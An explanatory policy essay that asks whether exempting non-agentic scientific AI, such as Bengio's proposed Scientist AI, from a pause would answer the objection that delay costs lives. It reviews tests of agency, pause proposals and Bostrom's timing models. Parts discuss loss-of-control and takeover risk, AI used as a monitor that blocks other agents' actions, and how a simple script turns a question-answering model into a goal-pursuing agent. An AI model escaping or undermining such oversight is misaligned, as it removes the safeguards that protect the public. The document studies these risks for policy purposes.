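# Would exempting non-agentic scientific AI answer the objection that an AI pause costs lives?

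## What is the exemption, and which systems would it cover?

Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want to pause development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) because they fear that companies will build systems nobody can control. Opponents reply that AI may speed up medicine, so a pause would delay cures and people would die waiting. The exemption is an answer to this opportunity-cost objection. Under it, a pause would halt or slow general AI and agentic AI (AI that pursues goals by planning and taking actions over many steps), but work on scientific AI that only predicts and explains would continue.

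People who worry about the dangers of AI also take the objection seriously. In the interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei recalled relatives who died of diseases that became curable a few years later. In the same answer, he acknowledged that AI might threaten humanity, though he did not advocate a pause at the time.

### Kinds of pause

Here, a pause means a legal or agreed halt, or an enforced slowdown, in developing the most capable AI systems. The term covers policies that would hold back medicine to very different degrees. A permanent ban forbids a type of system, usually superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A conditional halt stops development until developers meet some test, such as providing good evidence that they can control the next generation of systems. A paced slowdown lets work continue at a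 reduced rate, for instance under a treaty that limits how fast training runs may grow.

Actual proposals do not always fit neatly into one category. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It set a minimum length for the halt but no test for ending it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought this far too little. In TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, enforced through a ceiling on computing power that would be lowered as algorithms improved. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centres. Anton Leicht, in *Press Play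 To Continue*, opposes the bill and treats it as one version of a pause, since frontier development depends on data centres.

How much an exemption has to do depends on what the pause restricts. A legal threshold set in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model) doesn't restrict models below it, so a small model of protein structures may need no exemption. A freeze on data centres would affect both medical and general models, because they run on much the same hardware. An exemption would then have to reserve machines for certain users, which is harder to administer than a list of permitted models.

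### What makes a system agentic

Any rule that exempts "non-agentic" AI needs a test for agency. The fullest attempt at one comes from Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into three "pillars". *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) restates them for LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio launched in June 2025.

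- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and execute code.
- **Goal-directedness** is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that brings the preferred outcomes about.
- **Intelligence** covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what one knows.

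Goal-directedness is the least obvious of these. Formally, a system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it acquires one if its developers put double weight on one of the categories. In this strict sense, a program that reads chest scans has a preference if its developers count a missed tumour as twice as bad as a false alarm. Nobody fears such a program, because it can do almost nothing and its knowledge is limited to scans. The definition therefore needs all three pillars, and a law that simply forbade "goals" would catch harmless software.

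Each pillar is a matter of degree, and the claims about them have softened. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues held that eliminating any one pillar would be enough to mitigate most categories of loss-of-control risk. A year later, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote only that removing one "substantially reduces" the associated risks. The earlier design "eliminates" goal-directedness, while the later one has "a marked lack" of it. Legislators would be safer relying on the later wording. No natural point on these scales separates a tool from an agent, so a regulator would have to choose a threshold and defend it.

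### Scientist AI

Bengio's proposed system, Scientist AI, is meant to be highly intelligent but have few ways to act on the world and no goals about how the world turns out. The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories to explain observations, written as statements of cause and effect. An inference machine then uses those theories to give the probability of a particular answer to a question.

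Both parts follow Bayes' rule. Each theory gets a weight that depends on how simple it is and how well it fits:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The first factor on the right, the prior, halves with every extra bit of information needed to state the theory, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less likely. To answer a question, the inference machine averages over the theories and does not pick a winner:

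P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose two equally simple theories of a lung disease fit the evidence equally well. A drug has an 80% chance of helping a patient under one theory and a 10% chance under the other. Scientist AI should answer 45%, the average of the two. An ordinarily trained network may settle on either theory and report its figure with unwarranted confidence. Nobody can compute this average over every possible theory, so a neural network has to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had so far explored the necessary methods only on short theories within single domains.

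Several features are meant to keep the system from having goals. It carries no memory from one query to the next. Ideally, each query has exactly one correct probability, which leaves the system no room to choose an answer for its effects. Fornasiere and colleagues add a training condition called consequence invariance, which means that no training signal may depend on an answer's effects in the world. This excludes standard reinforcement learning, in which a model gets feedback on the outcomes of its actions. They also rewrite the training text to attribute claims to their sources. "This drug is safe" becomes "the manufacturer reported that this drug is safe", and the system has to infer whether the drug is safe. Their version of the design pairs a generator, which may produce hypotheses and even misleading arguments, with a neutral estimator that judges them.

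The 2025 paper lists three uses:

1. a tool to help human scientists speed up research, including in healthcare;
2. a guardrail that checks the actions an agentic AI proposes and blocks dangerous ones;
3. a research tool to help people build still smarter, superintelligent AI more safely.

Only the first of these uses answers the opportunity-cost objection. The third is work towards what many supporters of a pause want to stop, and an exemption for Scientist AI would permit it unless the rule also limited how the system could be used. In its launch statement, LawZero (2025) described this third use more mildly, as advancing the understanding of AI risks and how to avoid them.

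Scientist AI does not yet exist as a finished system, so if a pause began tomorrow, there would be no general scientific system of this type to exempt. Under the 2025 plan, the short-term version is a guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, and the full design, trained from scratch, comes later. In July, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presented LawZero's formal safety case as support for an AI that monitors and blocks other models. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described an organisation with $40 million from philanthropic backers and a system still to build.

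### Three classes of scientific AI

It helps to sort scientific AI into three classes, here with a task from the same imaginary programme to treat a lung disease.

| Class | How it works | Task | Under the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scientific model | Makes predictions in one scientific domain | Predict the three-dimensional structure of a protein that a drug should bind to | Continues |
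| General non-agentic system | Answers questions across domains, with stated uncertainty | Give the probability that a particular drug will treat the disease | Continues |
| Scientific agent | Carries out research steps itself | Search the literature, choose compounds, have a laboratory robot test them, and plan the next round from the results | Falls under the pause |

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is the best-known system in the first class. Scientist AI would belong to the second. Whether these two classes can do enough of the scientific work without the third is a separate question, and whether the exemption answers the objection depends heavily on it.

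The boundary between the second class and the third is easy to cross. A short script can make a question-answering model part of a scientific agent. The user writes a goal into the script, such as finding a compound that blocks a certain enzyme. The script prompts the model for what a skilled chemist would do next to reach that goal, passes the answer to a laboratory robot, adds the robot's result to the prompt, and repeats. The model is unchanged and still retains nothing between prompts, but the script supplies a goal, the lengthening prompt serves as a memory, and the robot provides affordances. Bengio and colleagues describe this conversion themselves and note that a user could cause it inadvertently.

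So a regulator cannot exempt a model by inspecting the model alone, and the rule must also cover how people use it. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that access to Scientist AI would need to be restricted and regulated, and they are optimistic that two limits might suffice for a public interface: users may ask only for facts, and they may not ask about the behaviour of agents. The question about the skilled chemist would fail the second limit. A different script could pass both by asking for the probability that each of ten thousand compounds blocks the enzyme, then printing the best twenty for a chemist to look at. That script is a loop with a goal, but it is also ordinary drug screening, which any workable exemption ought to allow. The better dividing line is probably how much the loop can do before a person has to approve the next step.

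An ordinary chatbot may have goals even if it looks non-agentic, as when it simply answers a user's medical question. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* argues that language models pick up goals implicitly from the human writing they learn to imitate, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds that training a model to please its users gives it a stake in the effects of its outputs. On this view, a general chatbot does not qualify for the exemption merely because somebody uses it for science, even with every tool switched off.

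An exemption for non-agentic AI would exclude scientific agents with narrow knowledge unless legislators deliberately added them. Bengio and colleagues mention one such agent, a system that operates a robotic apparatus for drug discovery. They think these agents might be safe enough if both their knowledge and their actions stay within their speciality, but warn that narrow systems could collude. Systems that combine agents with narrow tools may become the norm. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that he expects people to send biological questions to AI agents, which will call on a suite of narrow tools and explain the results in plain language. The exemption would cover only the tools, and a biologist used to the combination would notice the loss of the agent.

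### Where the reply came from

The proposed exemption is about as old as the current campaign for a pause. In his TIME article of 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that if he could make any law he wanted, he "might carve out a single exception" for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology. These systems could not be trained on text from the internet or developed to the level where they start talking or planning. He also said that he would drop the idea immediately if it complicated the ban.

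Almost as soon as a moratorium was proposed, a Twitter user, Josh Cason, raised the objection by asking what it offered people with a terminal illness who could not wait for it to end. Kelsey Piper (2023), in *The costs of caution*, thought he deserved a proper answer. She pointed out that about 150,000 people die every day, nearly all from causes that sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent, but she still favoured going slower because a catastrophe would be irreversible.

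One reader of *The costs of caution* replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that if the danger comes from large language models and the medical benefits come from other kinds of AI, then "caution on LLMs doesn't delay other awesome stuff". A footnote to the comment conceded that a language model might itself automate medical research. Another reader argued that a model as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language would already threaten civilisation. Both points still count against the exemption. The possibility raised in the footnote has become more serious as general models have taken on scientific work, and the worry about viruses concerns misuse, which a model's lack of goals does nothing to prevent.

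Bengio was working towards a similar position by another route. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), a technical paper on detecting goals in AI systems, cites his 7 May 2023 post "AI Scientists: Safe and Useful AI?". By 2025, Bengio and colleagues had also suggested a political argument, that countries may find it easier to agree on rules against the most acute risks if they can get many of AI's benefits safely.

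That September, Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, returned to the subject in *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* (2025). The note imagines using a weak AI to translate medical papers into bare facts in a special-purpose language, then training a second AI on those facts alone, so that it learns nothing about programming, human psychology or the people who might switch it off. MIRI allows that such a project might find cures for cancer and many disorders of ageing before the first warning sign required it to stop. But it argues that general intelligence is useful in medicine, so an AI that keeps getting better at medicine will eventually get smarter in general. MIRI would trust only a handful of people to run the project and would rather nobody tried.

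Two different exemptions have been proposed. Yudkowsky and MIRI would make a system safer by limiting what it learns, whereas Bengio would let it learn about everything but keep it from having goals. A protein-structure model could qualify for either exemption. Bengio's Scientist AI would clearly fail Yudkowsky's conditions, because it is meant to learn from humanity's accumulated writing and answer questions on any subject.

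## What do current pause proposals say about medical and scientific AI?

Most pause proposals give little weight to whether a system has goals. Under these proposals, whether medical work stays legal depends on the computing power behind a model, the breadth of its abilities or the purpose of the research. Most narrow biology models would pass these tests, though the largest might not. Scientist AI would fail nearly all of the tests.

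### MIRI's draft treaty

The most explicit medical clauses appear in a draft treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a conditional halt under a coalition led by the United States and China. It would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The treaty's main tool is a set of limits on training compute:

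| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report their code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal |

For models that already existed when the treaty took effect, the ban on further training would start lower, at 10²³ FLOP.

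The draft's definition of AI covers both protein models and chatbots, so both would face the same limits, though Scher and colleagues concede that the definition may be too broad. The limits would have little effect on a small laboratory. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP. No one could run more than sixteen together outside a monitored facility, so a university with a larger cluster would have to declare it and admit inspectors. For runs in the middle band, the treaty's staff would get supervised access to all the training data, including any patient records.

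Two clauses deal with medicine. One permits and encourages research on specific applications, including medical diagnostics and drug discovery, as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The compute limits still apply to this research. The other lets the treaty's technical body grant exceptions to those limits for activities such as medical technology. An exception could allow a supervised run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or create a presumption of approval for a run in the middle band.

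Exceptions would be discretionary. The head of the technical body would have to judge the activity safe, and either the United States or China could veto the decision. Either government could therefore block a cancer model for reasons unrelated to its risk.

The encouragement of drug discovery is in tension with MIRI's own note on medical AI from two months earlier, in which MIRI preferred that nobody try to build an ever more capable medical system. The condition about general capabilities partly reconciles the two. A medical model may improve until the improvement starts to make it smarter in general, and a research division within the technical body would decide where that point lies.

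Much of today's medical use of AI would continue without any exception, because the treaty restricts training but lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that were already above the 10²⁴ limit in mid-2025. Prompting a model does not count as training it, so a laboratory could connect an existing chatbot to a search engine and a robot and use it as a scientific agent, a use the exemption would not allow.

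That permission assumes that running existing models does little to bring superintelligence closer, which has since become less plausible. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running the models of the day would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. They also held that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments must control its use as well as its training. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI might do* (2026) reported that METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. A treaty drafted now would probably have to limit how people run general models, and scientific agents built on those models would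 be hard to exempt.

### Two biology models above the limit

Two well-known models show how a compute limit can affect biology. ESM3, which EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, designs proteins. EvolutionaryScale reported that training its largest version took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 7% over the treaty's limit. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned from the DNA of organisms across the tree of life. By a common rule of thumb, training it took about six operations per parameter for every token of data, where a token is a single DNA letter.

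6 × 40 billion parameters × 9.3 trillion tokens ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is more than twice the limit. Without a specific exception, the treaty would have made it illegal to train either model at full size. People could still legally use existing copies, but could not give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

Training DeepSeek-V3, a general language model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues. Evo 2, which works only with DNA sequences, took roughly three-quarters as much. A compute limit low enough to cover DeepSeek-V3 with any margin will therefore also cover Evo 2, even though Evo 2 can't write software or hold a conversation as DeepSeek-V3 can.

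EvolutionaryScale could have brought ESM3 under the limit by training it on slightly less data, probably without losing much quality. A successor trained with ten times as much compute would be too far over the limit for this to work, so it could go ahead only if the technical body granted an exception and neither government vetoed it.

The limit might also fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability drops about threefold each year. After two more years at that rate, the treaty would have to cut its limit ninefold, to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, to hold general models at the same level of ability. The smaller version of Evo 2, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens, took about 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP by the same rule of thumb, just under that limit. The treaty's restrictions on research are meant to slow this trend, but if they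 failed, progress in chatbots would lead to a lower limit for biology models too.

Governments may have a separate reason to restrict large biology models, since someone might use them to design a weapon. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ FLOP. The threshold for other models was 10²⁶, a thousand times higher. A medical exception to a compute limit would do the opposite by allowing medical models more compute than others, and its drafters would need to address the weapons risk.

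### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a conditional halt to "advanced" AI. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the halt would last until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Companies would have to submit plans to the agency before development and get its approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

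The sponsors' summary contains no exception for medicine or for narrow models. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". An Associated Press report published by Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), also described a pause on only the most advanced systems. If that description is right, a protein-structure model would probably stay legal without an exemption because it is not one of those systems.

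Leaving this unstated makes the bill easier to attack. On the day Sanders and Casar announced it, a post on X with 309,000 views claimed that it would pause all AI development in the United States. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reproduced the post when he explained why he opposed the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepted that a temporary pause might be needed, perhaps for several years, but objected to a permanent ban by one country. An explicit line about medicine would not have answered his objection, but the sponsors could have quoted it to rebut the post.

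Scientist AI would face tighter restrictions than a protein model. The sponsors define a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Bengio's design aims at that level of ability, and the definition does not depend on goals, so Scientist AI would be permanently illegal if it worked as intended. A less capable agent could be approved once the halt ended.

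The bill also restricts AI systems that show warning signs, and these restrictions could affect more of medicine. According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call lists others, including the capacity to deceive humans and to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

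The last of these is a problem for biologists. A model that predicts which mutations let a virus escape antibodies can help researchers design vaccines, but the same predictions might help someone make the virus more dangerous. Read literally, the clause could ban such a model even if it were narrow and could do little by itself.

Reason's hostile article argues that the bill would outlaw AI that frontier laboratories have already built. The bill's sponsors claimed in a press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on the list. If this reading is right, the bill would harm medicine more in the short run than MIRI's treaty. The treaty lets people keep using existing models, while the bill's ban on possession would take some of them away from scientists and doctors.

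The sponsors' summary allows for a milder outcome, since the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. This may be practical for capabilities such as unauthorised hacking. Removing the ability to automate AI research is harder, because it draws on coding and data analysis skills that biologists also want. Penalties run to 20 years in prison and, according to Reason, cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so a cautious university might avoid even legal work that comes close to what is banned.

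An exemption would matter less under a narrower bill. Reason reports that in November Casar said a priority for the new Congress was a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. That bill would leave most medical AI untouched. Sanders's earlier data-centre bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would lift its freeze once Congress passed legislation to protect the public from AI. Until then, biologists could still train models on existing machines, but they would compete with everyone else for them.

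### Limits on autonomy and on pace

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, comes closer to a rule about agency. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the most dangerous systems combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he proposes lighter regulation for systems that lack any of the three. Scientist AI would be general and intelligent but not autonomous. Under his proposal, it would face closer scrutiny than a protein model, but its design alone would not make it illegal.

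Aguirre would also cap training compute at 10²⁷ FLOP. This is about 450 times what Evo 2 used, so current biology models would need no special permission. A system trained with more compute than the cap allows would be illegal even if it were non-agentic.

Amodei rejects a halt and proposes slowing AI development instead. This would not make any category of medical AI illegal, so an exemption would restore less than it would under a halt. Each new general model would still reach medicine later, and exempting narrow models would not shorten that delay.

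### How a rule about agency differs

Two hypothetical systems show the difference. The first is a version of Scientist AI trained with 10²⁵ FLOP that matches human experts across the sciences. The second is a drug company's robot chemist, a small system that knows only chemistry but plans and runs its own experiments. It resembles the narrow agent that Bengio and colleagues thought might be safe enough.

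| Test | Source | Scientist AI | Robot chemist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | MIRI's treaty limits | Stops | Continues |
| Breadth of ability | Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence | Stops | Continues |
| Application | MIRI's research clause | Probably stops, because it advances general capabilities | Continues |
| Absence of agency | The exemption | Continues | Stops |

For these two systems, the exemption gives the opposite result from every other test, so its supporters cannot treat the existing medical clauses as a first version of it. They would have to persuade legislators to permit a general system larger than MIRI's treaty allows, and to stop a laboratory robot that the same treaty would encourage.

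Legislators could combine the tests. Exempting systems that are either narrow or non-agentic would let both Scientist AI and the robot chemist continue, but the exemption would carry the risks of both. Requiring systems to be both narrow and non-agentic would stop those two projects while still allowing ESM3 and Evo 2. This stricter version would be the easiest to add to the current proposals. It would need a clause that lifts the compute limit for named types of biological model, with separate checks against misuse, and general scientific systems would remain paused.

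## How strong is the argument that a pause costs lives?

An exemption is worth bargaining for only if the objection it answers has real force. Written out in steps, the opportunity-cost objection is:

1. People are dying of conditions that better medicine could cure.
2. Advanced AI would bring the cures sooner.
3. A pause would delay that AI.
4. The delay would cost more lives than the pause would save by lowering catastrophe risk, the probability that launching superintelligence kills or permanently disempowers humanity.

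Few people dispute that better medicine could save many of those now dying. The hope that AI will provide it comes partly from the people building AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that if a pause delayed major medical discoveries by a decade, it could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people alive today.

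The most careful defence of the last step comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will soon die without the operation. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

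Barnett's figure of a billion deaths looks too high for a pause that starts soon. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 620 million over ten years. Yearly deaths will rise as populations age, so a billion is conceivable for a ten-year pause later in the century, but only if AI would have prevented nearly all deaths in that decade.

The same daily figure amounts to 62 million deaths a year, or 0.76% of the 8.2 billion people alive. A one-year pause that cut catastrophe risk by more than about 0.76 percentage points would therefore save lives on balance, even if AI could have prevented every one of those deaths. A ten-year pause would need to cut the risk by about 7.6 points, or 12 points using Barnett's figure.

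So the important number is how much a pause reduces the risk of extinction. Barnett thinks faster AI is the prudent choice for someone who puts that risk below about 15%, and delay is rational for someone who puts it above 50%. But a person who puts the risk at only 10%, and expects a five-year pause to halve it, should favour the pause, because it removes 5 percentage points of risk and does harm equivalent to at most 3.8 points. Amodei expects AI to produce cures quickly but still wants to slow down, because he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

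### Launch now or never

Bostrom's simplest model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That chance is about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the catastrophe risk, launching raises life expectancy when:

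(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If success added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing itself remained untreated, the limit would be much lower:

x < 1 − 40/60 ≈ 33%

Bostrom has since said that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this model. The model shows only that launching would raise average life expectancy up to that level of risk. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, in which case the tolerable chance of building such a system would be even higher, plausibly 100%. That follows only because the model counts deaths and ignores catastrophes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their world.

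### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom next asks how long it is worth waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting exposes people to background mortality, the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes if superintelligence is not built. The delay that maximises life expectancy is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p₀ is the catastrophe risk today and r is the rate at which research lowers it. Annual background mortality is m₀ = 1/40 (2.5%) before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. If the expression inside the square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. Another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it reduces the catastrophe risk by more than the chance that a person dies that year and so misses a launch that would have succeeded.

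| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

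(For a 95% risk falling by 1% a year, Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years, apparently a misprint. His formula gives the 31.4 years shown here.)

Delays are longest when safety research is slow but still useful. If research is very fast, it is soon finished, and if it achieves almost nothing, there is little point in waiting.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay in Bostrom's model is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. About 21% of the people alive today die during the wait, but 64% survive both the wait and the launch, compared with 50% if the launch happens at once. On these figures, a pause of nearly a decade saves lives overall.

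The model also exaggerates the cost of short delays. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right average lifespan but spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. The actual rate today is about 0.76%. Using that figure in the formula raises the best delay from 9.4 years to about 20. This overcorrects, because the death rate will rise as today's population ages, so the best delay is probably between the two.

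Discounting, which gives less weight to years of life further in the future, also favours waiting. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years counts as about 18. The limit in the launch-or-never model therefore falls from 97% to about 44%. In the timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from an immediate launch to a delay of 29 years. Discounting makes little difference if the risk is falling quickly.

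However, if life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, the best delay for a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year drops from 11.3 years (with discounting) to 6.7. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, so Bostrom then allows for risk aversion, which raises the delay to 8.4 years.

### Moving fast, then pausing

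Bostrom's practical advice comes from a fuller model, which separates the time before developers have a system ready to launch from the time after. Once they have the system, he reasons, they can study and test it directly, so safety research should speed up and then slow down as the easier problems run out. He assumes risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, at 25% for the next year, at 5% or 10% for five more years, and at 2% after that.

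Suppose such a system is five years away, the risk today is 50%, and research lowers that risk by 5% a year until then. The best pause once the system is ready is then 1.3 years, exactly the length of the two fast periods. If developers could also bring the system forward, the best plan in the model would be to have it ready immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years and launch at a remaining risk of about 26%. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

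The advice depends on the burst of safety progress, but Bostrom assumes the rate of that progress without measuring it. It also requires someone to be able to stop at the critical moment. He notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals, and that it may be unclear which company is leading. A company that paused for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead before the pause ended, so a pause that long would need government action or an agreement between rivals.

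Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. A pause that came too early might discredit a later one. Work could move to less careful countries, and an exemption for national security could push AI development into the military. Better chips and algorithms could accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump when it ended. A temporary halt could also become permanent. Each of these would weaken the case for a pause, but he does not estimate by how much. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

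### A failed launch kills the same patients

The most direct reply to the claim that delay would cause more deaths than it prevents comes from Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they accept that delay would cause deaths if superintelligence were safe. But they think an unsafe superintelligence "kills exactly the same people" as the diseases would, along with everyone else.

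Bostrom's arithmetic already counts a gain for patients only if the launch succeeds. With a 99% risk and no safety progress, never launching is also the best choice in his model. The disagreement is about how large the risk is and how quickly research can reduce it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a rushed launch would almost certainly kill everyone, and a reader who agrees with them should reject the objection even if they accept Bostrom's model.

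Some failures might be worse than death. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader called cousin_it suggests that powerful people might get an AI to obey them and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. *Nick Bostrom: Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, also lists the omission of such outcomes among the paper's biggest weaknesses. If every failure were as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, the limit in the launch-or-never model would fall from 97% to about 49%.

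### The 1,400-year assumption

The claim that AI would bring cures sooner can mean anything from curing most major diseases to stopping ageing altogether. Curing most major diseases would be an enormous achievement, but people would still age and die. The 97% limit holds only if medicine stops ageing.

Forum readers called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, and one pointed out that a million or a billion years would favor an immediate launch in nearly every case. Bostrom considers 1,400 conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But the result depends heavily on this assumption, since his risk limit is only 33% if superintelligence adds 20 years of life. The timing model is just as sensitive. With a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, replacing 1,400 years with 60 roughly doubles the best delay, from 9.4 years to 19.5.

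Discounting future years makes the exact length of life matter much less. At a discount rate of 3% a year, even a million years of life would raise the launch-or-never limit only from 44% to about 45%. A supporter of a fast launch who discounts the future therefore has to argue that life would become much better, because making it longer adds almost nothing to the case.

### Future generations

Bostrom counts only people who exist now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later, which makes extinction far worse than eight billion deaths. Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for future work, but he notes that his 2003 paper found that even very long delays could be best on that view if they made extinction less likely.

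In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the LessWrong user habryka objected that this reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that governments in practice give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

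Barnett's more radical defence is that if AI systems replaced humanity, they could build a civilisation whose members' lives matter as much as ours, so the future would not be empty. He thinks the usual argument for delay depends on an unstated preference for the human species. His defence works only if the AI successors would have experiences that matter morally, and nobody knows whether they would. Even if they did, that would not help the patients whose lives are the basis of the objection to a pause.

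The result changes if people care even modestly about the future. One forum reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the example where a 50% risk falls by a tenth each year, that would allow a delay of 19.6 years, up from the previous optimum of 9.4, and cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

An impersonal view still allows some risk, because humanity faces other threats while it waits, and superintelligence might help with them. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), which models the same choice, finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and suggests that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk. A few percent is far below most of the limits in Bostrom's later paper, and the gap comes largely from whether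 future people count.

### Killing 97% so that the rest live long

Another reader attacked the way the model adds up lives. In a footnote, Bostrom lets the catastrophe risk stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. His simplest model therefore gives the same score to a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people but lets the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second launch monstrous, yet the first is arguably worse, because the second would at least leave survivors to continue the human race.

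Bostrom replied that the simplest model leaves out fairness between people, which is one reason he built the others. He added that killing part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match. The reader answered that the later models have the same problem at lower percentages. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the timing model is when the risk is still 32%.

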